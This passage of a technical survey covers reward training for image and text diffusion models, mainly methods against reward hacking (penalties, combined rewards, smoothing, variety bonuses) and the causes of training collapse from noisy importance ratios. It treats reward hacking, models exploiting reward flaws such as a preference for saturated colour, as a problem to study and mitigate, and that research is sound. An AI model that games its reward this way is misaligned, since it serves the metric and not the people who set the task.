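GARDO matched the unpenalized run on GenEval and avoided most of that run's damage. But HPSv3 and PickScore both ended slightly below the original model's scores, so the phrase "without reward hacking" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result. When He and colleagues trained on text accuracy instead, the held-out scores also fell as training continued. Between steps 600 and 1,400, accuracy rose from 92% to 96% while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. Removing the division by the standard deviation helped only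 slightly, which suggests that it was not the main cause of the hacking here.

All of these are automatic scores. He and colleagues also count the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen tests, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize, so HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer evidence. The gate adds little computation because both extra models are small, but it depends on suitable models being available. He and colleagues leave open whether the approach would scale to video.

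Updating the reference model weakens the penalty. If each round of training reached its optimum before the reference moved, the first round would give $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling. Each later round would multiply this by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $n$ rounds the model would be at $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}$. Measured from the original model, the penalty weight would have shrunk from $\beta$ to $\beta/n$. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, but a moving reference still only slows the model's drift and doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

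This freedom helped models learn to count in an experiment by He and colleagues, who trained on prompts with one to nine objects and tested on ten. The original model produced the right number 1% of the time, GRPO with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ on all images 9%, GRPO without a penalty 28% and GARDO 38%. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model makes counting to ten harder to learn, because the original model can't do it reliably.

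### Using the reference model at sampling time

Annealed importance guidance, from Jena and colleagues, leaves training alone and changes the sampler. At each step, it mixes the noise predictions of the reference model and the trained model:

$$\hat\varepsilon = (1 - \gamma_t)\,\hat\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + \gamma_t\,\hat\varepsilon_{\mathrm{trained}},$$

with $\gamma_t$ rising from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The reference model therefore decides most of the composition, and the trained model adds most of the finish. This division of labour makes sense because most of the variety arises in the early steps.

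People preferred this mixed sampler in Jena and colleagues' study. It needs no retraining, but each step that runs both models takes two network passes instead of one. It is probably less effective against exploits in colour and texture, because the trained model still controls the late steps that determine them.

### Repairing the clipping

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) blames part of the overoptimization on clipping that doesn't work as intended. Write $\Delta$ for the change in the network's proposal since the images were sampled, $\eta$ for the size of the fresh noise at that step and $\xi$ for its random direction. The Gaussian formula gives

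$$\log\rho = \frac{\Delta\cdot\xi}{\eta} - \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\eta^2}.$$

The first term averages to zero, but the second is never positive, so log-ratios tend to be negative. If the ratios are too low, good images reach the upper clipping limit too rarely, and training keeps raising their probability when it should stop. The bias also varies between steps because $\eta$ does.

GRPO-Guard recentres and rescales the ratios at each step so the limit applies evenly, and rebalances the gradients across noise levels. Its developers report that this reduced the loss of image quality on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev without a strong KL penalty. The correction removes excessive updates but doesn't fix the flaws in the reward, so a long enough run could presumably still exploit them.

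### Combining rewards

The second group of remedies changes the reward. The simplest way is to train on several rewards at once, so that a drop in the others can offset the gain from exploiting one. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the model drew the right objects but often simplified or left out the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes and kept the objects. Combining the rewards delayed hacking and made it milder, but the shortcuts could still become dominant in a long training run, so they also recommend early stopping.

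Training on several rewards at once slows progress on each one. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations with their own method, which learns to predict the final reward from noisy intermediate images. The GenEval score reached 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward, and 0.92 when GenEval, HPS and the CLIP score were weighted equally. With GRPO, the corresponding scores were 0.96 and 0.77. This slowdown may account for part of the protection against overoptimization, since the model is optimized less for each reward after the same number of steps.

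Adding a second reward to training doesn't always improve that reward's score. When Chen and colleagues added the CLIP score to HPS, the final CLIP score under Flow-GRPO rose from 0.283 with HPS alone to 0.317, slightly above the original model's 0.315. Under DanceGRPO, it fell from 0.293 to 0.286. GenEval improved in both cases but stayed below the original model's score. The rewards also need to have different flaws. HPS and PickScore, for example, are both based on CLIP, so some of the same exploits may well work on both.

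The best evidence from human judgments for combined rewards is still Ban and colleagues' blind user vote on FLUX.2-dev. Their checks for known exploits are more targeted than another general score would be.

### A reward for intact objects

Hong and colleagues designed ArtifactReward to supplement other rewards by targeting the malformed objects they overlook. The reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes" when a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is asked whether an image contains artifacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the model. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

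On the 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 and tied in two. Counting each tie as half, that is 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards. The 80% would be too high if any of these pairs were also used to improve the question.

Hong and colleagues then added it to the rewards for Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated the results on the WISE benchmark:

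| Model size and reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1B, detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 1B, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Realism rose in every case. With HPS, the aesthetic score fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the lower score may not mean the images were worse. With the detector, which doesn't reward colour, both realism and the aesthetic score improved.

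The realism rating is more convincing than a rise in ArtifactReward because it comes from a different model than the reward. Still, both are vision-language models and could make the same mistakes. The benefit will probably carry over from Janus-Pro to diffusion models, because the reward depends only on finished images, but this is an inference. The method adds one pass of a 7-billion-parameter judge model per image.

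### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. They suspect that a reward model is least trustworthy where its score changes sharply with small changes to the pixels. Their method, RSA-FT, therefore replaces an image's score with roughly the worst score nearby. For an image $x$, it takes a short step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

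$$\tilde r(x) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right).$$

If a reward landscape has a broad hill and a tall, thin needle, the top of the needle scores highest, but every point around it scores low. Judging each point by the worst score nearby therefore ranks the hill above the needle. RSA-FT applies the same kind of worst-case shift to the diffusion model's weights and leaves the reward model unchanged.

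As evidence for the idea, Kim and Sim tracked sharpness while they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate.

The training results are more persuasive. With AlignProp, the HPS score on test prompts rose from about 25 to 32 when Kim and Sim added RSA-FT, and PickScore rose from 20.2 to 21.5. Without RSA-FT, PickScore had ended below the original model's 20.6. So the smoothed reward led to a higher training score and a higher held-out score together, which is the opposite of overoptimization. The gains were smaller for methods that already worked well. With ReFL, for example, PickScore rose from 21.96 to 22.13. (The paper's tables disagree on some ImageReward values, so those gains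 are less certain.)

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they say the study is too small to be conclusive. The method needs the reward's gradient, so in this form it suits training by backpropagation but not rewards that have no gradient, such as an object count. Shifting the weights takes an extra gradient computation at each update, which could nearly double the compute needed for training.

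### Correcting a known bias

D²-Align, from Chen and colleagues, tries to cancel the taste of one particular reward model. HPS measures how closely the embedding of an image matches the embedding of its prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of a glossy image, which brings it closer to what a person would say. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learn a vector $b$ that shifts the prompt's embedding $e$:

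$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \mathrm{normalize}(e \pm b).$$

They use $\omega = 1.5$, which gives $e + 2b$ apart from the normalization. In the first stage, they freeze the diffusion model and choose $b$ to raise the shifted score of its images. In the second stage, they freeze $b$ and train the diffusion model on the shifted score.

It isn't obvious why the first stage should find the bias. One possible reason is that raising the score of the original model's images makes the reward favour what those images already look like, so the correction acts as a pull towards the reference model. Whatever the reason, the results on FLUX.1-dev are good:

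| Model | HPS (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.240 | 1.670 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.241 | 1.664 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.239 | 1.703 | 0.517 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.246 | 1.771 | 0.636 |

D²-Align raised HPS less than the other two methods but did better on all three held-out scores. It also did slightly better than the original model on every dimension of DivGenBench, Chen and colleagues' test of variety. For instance, its style coverage was 0.253, compared with 0.179 for the original model.

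Some of this advantage may come from less optimization, since D²-Align updated the generator for only 20 steps and ended at a lower HPS score. But Chen and colleagues also ran their method with the uncorrected reward and got worse results on every measure, so the correction itself seems to matter. Their human raters also chose D²-Align most often. The vector takes about 2,000 training steps to become reliable, and a different reward model would presumably need its own.

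### Rewarding variety

Training with a better reward still pushes the model towards a single best image. The third set of remedies counters this by making each image's reward depend on the other images in its group.

GARDO has the simplest variety bonus. If an image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by $d$, the distance to the most similar image in the group. A bad image therefore gains nothing from being unusual. If two images both have an advantage of 1.5 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.30, their new advantages are 0.075 and 0.45, so the more unusual image gets six times as much reinforcement. Since these distances are usually well below 1, the formula mostly works by shrinking the reinforcement of near-duplicates.

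In He and colleagues' GenEval experiment, the bonus raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0, above the original model's 21.8. HPSv3 also rose, from 8.61 to 9.27. The bonus adds one pass of an image-embedding network per image. The bonus and the diversity measure both use DINOv3, so some of the diversity gain could be specific to how that network represents similarity.

*DiverseGRPO* rewards rare types of image instead. It sorts the images for a prompt into clusters and gives a larger bonus to images from smaller clusters. The equation from evolutionary theory shows why this can stop a collapse. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each image of type $k$ gets a bonus of $\lambda\log(1/w_k)$, where $w_k$ is that type's share. The shares stop changing when reward plus bonus is equal for all types, which gives

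$$w_k \propto e^{\bar r_k/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the plain, colourful and glossy images, which have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, make up 9%, 24% and 67% of the model's output. Longer training doesn't change these shares, but without the bonus it would push the glossy images' share towards 100%.

The method also applies its KL penalty more strongly in the early denoising steps, where most diversity arises, and leaves the later steps freer to refine the image. Its developers report 13% to 18% more diversity at matched quality scores. Matching quality makes the comparison fair, because any method can keep more diversity by optimizing less.

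*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes DRIFT, a method that excludes images with outlying rewards from the update so that a few extreme scores can't pull the model towards one type of image. DRIFT also varies the wording of the prompts and adds a reward for differences within a group of images. These steps address the narrow sampling that otherwise lets rare types disappear permanently.

None of these bonuses corrects the reward's mistakes. If HPS overrates saturated colour, a variety bonus may produce many different oversaturated images. Low variety and reward errors need separate remedies, which is why GARDO combines a variety bonus with a penalty on suspicious images.

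### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping is easy to add and works with every method above, but it is hard to know when to stop. Hacking can become visible after fewer than 200 steps or only after several hundred, depending on the reward and the training method, so no fixed number of steps suits every case. A held-out reward is a better guide. Developers can save the model regularly and keep the last version from before the held-out score began to fall.

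This only works if the held-out reward doesn't share the training reward's flaws. For example, a developer relying on the scores that Hong and colleagues tracked could have missed the distorted objects. A score also stops being independent once it influences training, as the aesthetic score and ImageReward do in GARDO. Sharpness might be another useful warning sign, since measuring it requires only the training reward, but nobody seems to have tested it as a stopping rule.

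Human raters are the best check on these remedies, but few of the remedies have been tested with them. Users voted blind on Ban and colleagues' combined reward, and human studies tested annealed importance guidance with 36 people, D²-Align with 20 and RSA-FT with 17. The results above for PRDP, GARDO and ArtifactReward are based on automatic scores, and the claim that KL only delays hacking is based on the researchers' own inspection of images.

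Developers also need to track diversity separately from quality. In the DiffusionNFT run with a KL penalty, diversity had fallen by more than a third after 400 steps, while HPSv3 and PickScore were both higher than the original model's. A developer watching only those two scores would have had no reason to stop training.

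## How is reward training adapted to text diffusion, and why do runs collapse?

GRPO uses the probability that the model assigns to each of its own answers, which a text diffusion model can't compute exactly. Researchers therefore train with estimates. Errors in these estimates can destabilize training until the reward falls, even when the reward function is perfect.

### What GRPO needs from the model

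GRPO uses the probability of an answer in three places. It uses the gradient of the log-probability to make good answers more likely, and the importance ratio to reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model. Its KL penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the same answer.

An autoregressive model supplies all of this in one pass. DDPO and Flow-GRPO avoid the problem in image models by using the probabilities of the denoising steps. Text diffusion models can do something similar because the network outputs token probabilities at every step, but this takes one pass per step, and a typical setup uses 128 steps to generate 256 tokens.

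In *GDSD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide existing methods by whether they follow the denoising steps. Following them is accurate in principle but requires a lot of computation. The other methods estimate the probability of the finished text from a few passes through the model.

Most of the experiments below use LLaDA-8B or Dream-7B, two open masked diffusion models, with rewards based on answers that a program can check. The usual tasks are GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 (500 competition problems), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and small Sudoku puzzles.

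### One pass with the whole answer hidden

The first method of this kind was diffu-GRPO, often called d1 after the paper that introduced it. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, wanted an estimate cheap enough to compute at every update. LLaDA's own procedure for estimating probabilities uses 128 random maskings, which would take too much time and memory. They instead hide the entire answer, run the network once, and add up the log-probabilities it gives to the actual tokens:

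$$\log p_\theta(x \mid c) \approx \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c', \text{all masks}).$$

Here $c'$ is the prompt $c$ with a few of its tokens hidden at random. The hidden tokens change with each update, so the model trains on a slightly different version of the same example each time. Zhao and colleagues found that this let them make more updates from each batch of answers, which reduces the compute needed for sampling.

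The one-pass estimate treats the tokens as if the model chose them all at once, each without seeing the others. Suppose a model fills in one word at a time and writes "San Francisco" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. "San Francisco" has a probability of 0.5, and "San Angeles" has almost none. But when both words are hidden, each word has a probability of 0.5 by itself, so the one-pass estimate is 0.25 for both "San Francisco" and "San Angeles".

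Despite this flaw, diffu-GRPO improved LLaDA in all 12 combinations of four tasks and three answer lengths. On Countdown with 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 31.3%. Zhao and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps from step 600 and reported the best one, so these results wouldn't reveal a later collapse.

The one-pass estimate is most accurate when the model is confident. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025) prove in *d-TreeRPO* that if a token's probability is at least 0.9 both in the one-pass estimate and along the route the sampler took, the two log-probabilities differ by at most 0.11. They therefore add a loss that makes the model more confident late in training, after it has had time to explore. This improves the estimate by making the model less random, which is a drawback where variety matters.

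### Hiding only part of the answer

A better estimate lets the network see some of the answer while it predicts the rest, as the ELBO does. But a single random masking gives no prediction for the tokens it leaves visible. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, describes Coupled-GRPO, which uses two complementary masks so that each token is hidden, and therefore predicted, exactly once. With two independent masks that each hide half the tokens, about a quarter of the tokens would get no prediction and another quarter would get two.

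Coupled-GRPO and a similar method, UniGRPO, split the ELBO into a contribution from each token and treat each contribution as a token probability. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) object that a single token's contribution can't be interpreted as a probability, because only the sum is a bound on the log-likelihood. Their method, ESPO, treats the whole answer as one action and gives it one importance ratio.

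This creates a new problem, because differences in the ELBO grow with the length of the answer. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 on average. Over 256 tokens that adds up to 12.8, and the ratio is $e^{12.8} \approx 360{,}000$. Ou and colleagues found training unusable with such ratios, so they divide the difference by the length $L$ before exponentiating:

$$\rho = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{old}}(x)}{L}\right).$$

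In the example, this gives $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$. The result is the $L$-th root of the ratio, so it no longer corrects exactly for the change in the model. Ou and colleagues accept this inexactness to keep updates stable.

The ESPO paper compared four training objectives on Sudoku, combining token-level or sequence-level ratios with the one-pass estimate or the ELBO. Both one-pass versions learned little. The token-level ELBO version did well at first and then collapsed, and only the sequence-level ELBO version learned steadily. After training with ESPO, LLaDA's accuracy averaged over three answer lengths rose from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown, but only from 75.9% to 82.0% on GSM8K. However, diffu-GRPO, which uses the one-pass estimate, raised Dream's Sudoku accuracy from 8.5% to 61.7% in the same paper.

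A badly chosen estimate of the KL penalty can also ruin a text diffusion run. Let $d$ be the reference model's ELBO for an answer minus the trained model's. A popular estimate of the penalty in language models is $e^d - 1 - d$, which is about 22,000 at $d = 10$ but only 9 at $d = -10$. When Ou and colleagues used this estimate, the reward stayed low. When they used the plain difference $-d$, it fluctuated and then fell to zero. Training was stable with $d^2/2$, which is 50 at both values of $d$.

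### Making bad answers less likely

The ELBO is a lower bound on an answer's true log-probability, so raising it far enough forces the log-probability up, but lowering it doesn't necessarily bring the log-probability down. If an answer's log-probability is −50 and its ELBO is −60, an update could reduce the ELBO to −70 and leave the probability unchanged.

GRPO lowers the probability of every answer that scores below its group's average, so this affects a large share of the training data. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, therefore use the ELBO for answers with a positive advantage and an upper bound for the others. The upper bound is

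$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x) = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \text{mask}]}{t}\; p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)^{\nu}\right] + C,$$

where $\nu \ge 1$ controls how tight it is and $C$ doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient.

The upper bound differs from the ELBO mainly in that it takes the logarithm after averaging. Suppose the network gives a token a probability of 0.9 under one mask and 0.01 under another. Ignoring the other factors, the average of the logarithms is −2.36, which mostly reflects the 0.01, while the logarithm of the average is −0.79, which mostly reflects the 0.9. Lowering the upper bound for a bad answer therefore mostly affects the contexts where the model confidently produces that answer.

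This guarantee is also limited, because an upper bound far above the true value can fall a long way before it forces the true value down. The logarithm of an average over a few random masks is also a biased estimate, so Wang and colleagues found the pure upper bound compute-intensive and unstable. They mix it with the ELBO for the bad answers.

SPG also changes which tokens to mask. LLaDA usually generates text one block at a time, so during sampling the blocks before the current one are finished and the blocks after it are fully masked. SPG imitates this by picking one block and masking random tokens in it and every token after it. Compared with the best earlier methods, SPG raised accuracy by 27.0 points on Sudoku and 18.4 on Countdown, but by only 3.6 on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH500.

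### Following the actual steps

Trajectory-based methods record which tokens the sampler revealed at each step and compute their probabilities in the context the model actually had. If $S_k$ is the set of positions revealed at step $k$ and $x_k$ is the partly masked text before it, the log-probability of the tokens along the route is

$$\sum_k \sum_{i \in S_k} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_k).$$

The full probability of the route also includes the choice of which positions to unmask, which depends on the model's confidence. Training on the steps of the route removes the mismatch between random masks and the contexts that occur in generation. CJ-GRPO, MDPO and TraceRL all train this way.

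Pan and colleagues use a tree to assign credit to individual steps. From a partly finished text, the model samples several continuations, then several continuations of each of those, until all the answers are complete. The value of a partial text is the average reward of the complete answers sampled from it. A continuation gets credit for raising that average, so an early mistake counts against the step that made it, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage. But the number of answers grows quickly. Four branches at each of four levels produce 256 complete answers for one prompt.

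Training on only some of the steps also saves computation. *Fork-dLLM* (2026) proposes a sampler that usually reveals several tokens at once but reveals only one at certain steps. At those steps, the network's output gives the exact importance ratio for the revealed token, so training on them alone needs no approximation. The method builds on JustGRPO, whose faster variant generates the training answers autoregressively and so does not sample in parallel during training.

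### Training without a likelihood

GDSD, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, avoids the probability of the finished text altogether. It starts from the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies an output's old probability by an exponential of its reward. Tang and colleagues show that the same kind of formula applies to the network's predictions for a partly masked text $x_t$. Training can then be a regression towards this target:

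$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x \mid x_t)} - \psi A(x)\right)^{2} + \beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid x_t)}\right)^{2}.$$

$A$ is the advantage and $\psi$ sets its weight. All three models receive the same masked text, and each log-probability is a sum over tokens, computed in one pass. This formula omits the normalizing constant, which nobody can compute. Tang and colleagues either leave it out or cancel it by centring, which subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary from each token's log-probability.

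If $\psi A = 0.5$, training raises the log-probability of the hidden tokens until it is 0.5 above its old value, and lowers it if it overshoots. The second term pulls it towards the reference model. This resembles PRDP, a regression method for image models that removed the constant by comparing pairs of images. Nothing in the loss is exponentiated, so a noisy estimate can't turn into an enormous weight. The masks that occur during sampling still differ from the random masks used in training, but that mismatch no longer enters through a ratio.

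On Sudoku with Dream, GDSD averaged 81.3% without centring and 91.4% with it, compared with 71.8% for ESPO. The gains on LLaDA were smaller. On GSM8K, for example, GDSD without centring reached 85.4%, compared with 84.2% for SPG.

### How noise becomes collapse

Methods that keep the importance ratio need to control its errors. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, trained all of a model's weights with GRPO, and the reward collapsed at about step 300. They trace this to the way an estimated ratio splits into two factors:

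$$\hat\rho = e^{\Delta}\, e^{\eta}.$$

In the estimated ratio $e^{\Delta + \eta}$, $\Delta$ is the real change in the ELBO since the model produced the answer, and $\eta$ is the error from estimating that change with a few random masks. An error of 6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) multiplies the ratio by about 400, while an error of −6 divides it by 400. These two errors average to zero, but the factors they produce average to about 200. If $\eta$ follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, the average of $e^\eta$ is $e^{4.5} \approx 90$, so the estimated ratio averages about 90 even when the model hasn't changed and the true ratio is 1.

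GRPO clips high ratios only for answers with a positive advantage, and low ratios only for answers with a negative one. With a clip range of 0.2 and an estimated ratio of 400, an answer with an advantage of +1 contributes the smaller of 400 and 1.2, so the ratio is clipped. An answer with an advantage of −1 contributes the smaller of −400 and −1.2, which is −400. This makes sense when ratios are exact, because the model should move quickly away from a bad answer that really has become 400 times as likely. But when the 400 is only noise, that answer gets hundreds of times the weight of other answers and the model takes a huge step in response to an estimation error.

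That step makes the next one riskier because the model is now further from the version that produced the answers. $\Delta$ is therefore larger for some of them, and a smaller error is enough to produce an extreme ratio. Zhong and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop. Their proof shows how it can arise during repeated updates on one group of answers, assuming that a single bad answer dominates the update and that lowering its probability raises that of another bad answer. The proof doesn't show that every run must enter such a loop.

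They also observed estimated ratios as high as 100,000 (a log-ratio of 11.5) for single answers. In the ESPO run, such outliers came with gradients more than 10,000 in size. Ou and colleagues' division by length should shrink such ratios drastically, so the largest values were presumably computed without it.

### Two fixes

StableDRL, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, clips every ratio whatever the sign of the advantage. It also divides the update by the sum of the clipped ratios $\tilde\rho_j$ instead of by the number of answers:

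$$\frac{\sum_j \tilde\rho_j\, A_j\, g_j}{\sum_j \tilde\rho_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for answer $j$. The clip setting of 5 allows ratios up to 6.

Suppose four answers have estimated ratios of 400, 1, 1 and 1. Clipping reduces the 400 to 6, and dividing each ratio by the group's sum then gives the first answer 67% of the weight and the others 11% each. Without clipping, the first answer would get 99%. The division matters when the ratios of a whole group are off. If all four were 6, clipping alone would make the update six times too large, but the division brings it back to normal size.

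Runs with only one of the two fixes still collapsed. The clip setting mattered as well, with stable training at 1 and 5 and sudden collapse at 100 and 1,000. With both fixes, Zhong and colleagues trained all the weights for more than 1,000 steps. These are LLaDA's accuracies, averaged over three answer lengths:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
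| d1 | 78.0 | 35.6 | 32.1 | 23.0 |
| SPG | 83.0 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| StableDRL | 84.2 | 41.8 | 83.5 | 91.5 |

StableDRL beats the best earlier method by only 1.2 to 2.5 points. Zhong and colleagues explain that ESPO and SPG limited the damage by training a small set of added weights or by stopping early, so the published scores for those methods come from before any collapse.

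One of the paper's comparisons is weaker than it looks because the GRPO run that collapsed was on GSM8K, while the StableDRL run beside it was on Countdown. In a separate stress test, Zhong and colleagues ran all three methods on GSM8K. For 70% of the answers, they estimated the new model's ELBO with easy masks and the old model's with hard ones, which inflated the ratios without changing the rewards. ESPO collapsed immediately with this change and later in training without it. StableDRL kept improving in both cases.

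### Is ratio noise the only cause?

Zhong and colleagues also tried fixing every ratio at 1, which removes this noise completely, and the reward still collapsed. SPG, which uses no ratios, also collapsed in both versions of the stress test, so noisy ratios can't be the only cause. Zhong and colleagues attribute SPG's collapse to bias from reusing an older model's answers without correction, which builds up as the model changes. Removing the ratios therefore replaces noise with bias, unless the method draws fresh answers for every update.

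Autoregressive training can collapse in a similar way. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training for a trillion-parameter language model, in which one program generates the answers and another computes the updates. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Clipping the ratios only delayed the collapse, which came at around step 2,700. Using the training program's own probabilities in the ratio's numerator kept training stable. Text diffusion is more exposed to this problem because random masks and a loose bound also introduce errors.

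Making the estimates less noisy also helps. If both models are evaluated with the same masks, their errors partly cancel, and before the first update they cancel exactly because the models are identical. VRPO, a method for training on preference pairs, shares masks for this reason. In *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by generating less of each answer. They copy 5% of the tokens from an earlier answer and fill in the last tokens in a single step. They never copy tokens from the final answer, since the model could then earn the reward without solving the problem.

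Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the ELBO difference limits both the bias and the variance of the GRPO loss. Their proof assumes that this difference never exceeds a fixed size, which rules out the rare, enormous errors in Zhong and colleagues' account. The proof therefore supports reducing ordinary noise but doesn't show that doing so prevents collapse.

### The same noise in image models

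Image researchers met this problem when they tried to replace the probabilities of denoising steps with an ELBO. Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy (2026), in *V-GRPO*, used the ordinary denoising loss in place of the log-probability in GRPO, and a straightforward version was unstable. The loss depends heavily on the noise level, so if one image in a group happens to get high noise levels and another low ones, their estimates differ for reasons unrelated to the images. Larger losses also come with larger gradients, so how much each image counts depends partly on chance.

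Three changes together reduced the relative variation of the estimates within a group from 0.170 to 0.038. All images for a prompt share the same noise levels and the same random noise. The noise levels are spread evenly over the schedule, one from each equal interval. A weighting keeps losses of different sizes comparable.

Training on FLUX.1-dev became unstable again without either the shared noise or the even spacing. Training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stayed stable when any single change was removed, so the risk of instability also depends on the model. On FLUX, training didn't converge with two sampled noise levels per image. Four were enough, and eight added little. Zhong and colleagues used two random masks per answer for LLaDA and relied on their fixes to limit the remaining noise.

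V-GRPO then matched or beat methods based on denoising steps. It matched MixGRPO, a leading method of that kind, in half as many training steps. It kept GRPO's one-sided clipping, which was usually enough to keep training stable. This suggests the clipping flaw is tolerable when the estimates are steady. On FLUX, the KL penalty didn't suppress the spikes in the loss, but it did help the model keep skills it had already learned.

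### Comparing the methods in one framework

Each of these papers ran its own comparison, usually with its own code and test settings. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, implemented several methods in a single framework. These are the results for the five that they tested on both models:

| Method | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, MATH | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 76.5 | 34.6 | 77.2 | 39.6 |
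| d1 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 85.3 | 41.0 | 80.3 | 40.4 |
| CJ-GRPO | 85.6 | 39.2 | 85.7 | 50.7 |
| SPG | 83.5 | 40.6 | 59.4 | 25.2 |
| BGPO | 82.3 | 40.0 | 83.9 | 48.9 |

BGPO uses a different lower bound that needs less memory to optimize. All five methods improved LLaDA, with similar scores. d1's crude one-pass estimate did about as well as SPG's two bounds, which is hard to reconcile with the large advantages over d1 reported for newer methods. However, those advantages were largest on Countdown and Sudoku, and this comparison covers only mathematics.

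On Dream, SPG lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.2% to 59.4%, while every other method raised it. The same implementation worked on LLaDA, so the problem is probably specific to combining SPG with Dream. For instance, SPG's masks imitate block-by-block generation, which may suit Dream less well. Pan and colleagues left Dream out of their experiments because its inconsistent output format made several methods unstable. CJ-GRPO, which trains on the sampler's actual steps, did best on Dream in both tests, but each method was run only once, so this is weak evidence of a general advantage.

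### Telling collapse from overoptimization

Training collapse and overoptimization both end in worse answers, so a final accuracy like SPG's 59.4% can't distinguish them. Developers can tell them apart by the training reward, which falls during a collapse and keeps rising during overoptimization. A developer who saves only the best checkpoint on a test set may not notice either problem.

Collapse and overoptimization also need different remedies. Clipping importance ratios, as StableDRL does, doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong answers, and a better reward model doesn't make those ratios less noisy. Preventing collapse may even lead to more overoptimization, because the model trains for longer.

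The experiments here offer little evidence about that risk. Their rewards mostly check whether an answer is correct, which leaves few flaws to exploit, and test accuracy usually rose with training. A possible exception is Countdown, where centring in GDSD made LLaDA's training steadier but lowered its average test accuracy from 83.1% to 80.4%. Tang and colleagues suspect that centring helps the model fit the training reward, including details that don't carry over to new problems. That would be a mild case of reward rising without answers improving, but ordinary overfitting to the training problems would produce the same result.

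## Does training on preference pairs avoid the failures?

Training directly on preference pairs removes the separate reward model and the importance ratio, so it avoids some of the failures described so far, but not overoptimization. In image models, long training on pairs has made the pictures worse while the gap between preferred and rejected images kept widening. For text diffusion, researchers report better benchmark scores, but they couldn't detect the same problem from those scores.

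### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dates from 2023. It starts from the optimum under a KL penalty, which reweights the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels, as it does in PRDP. Write $x^w$ for the preferred output and $x^l$ for the rejected one, and put the trained model $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$. The difference becomes

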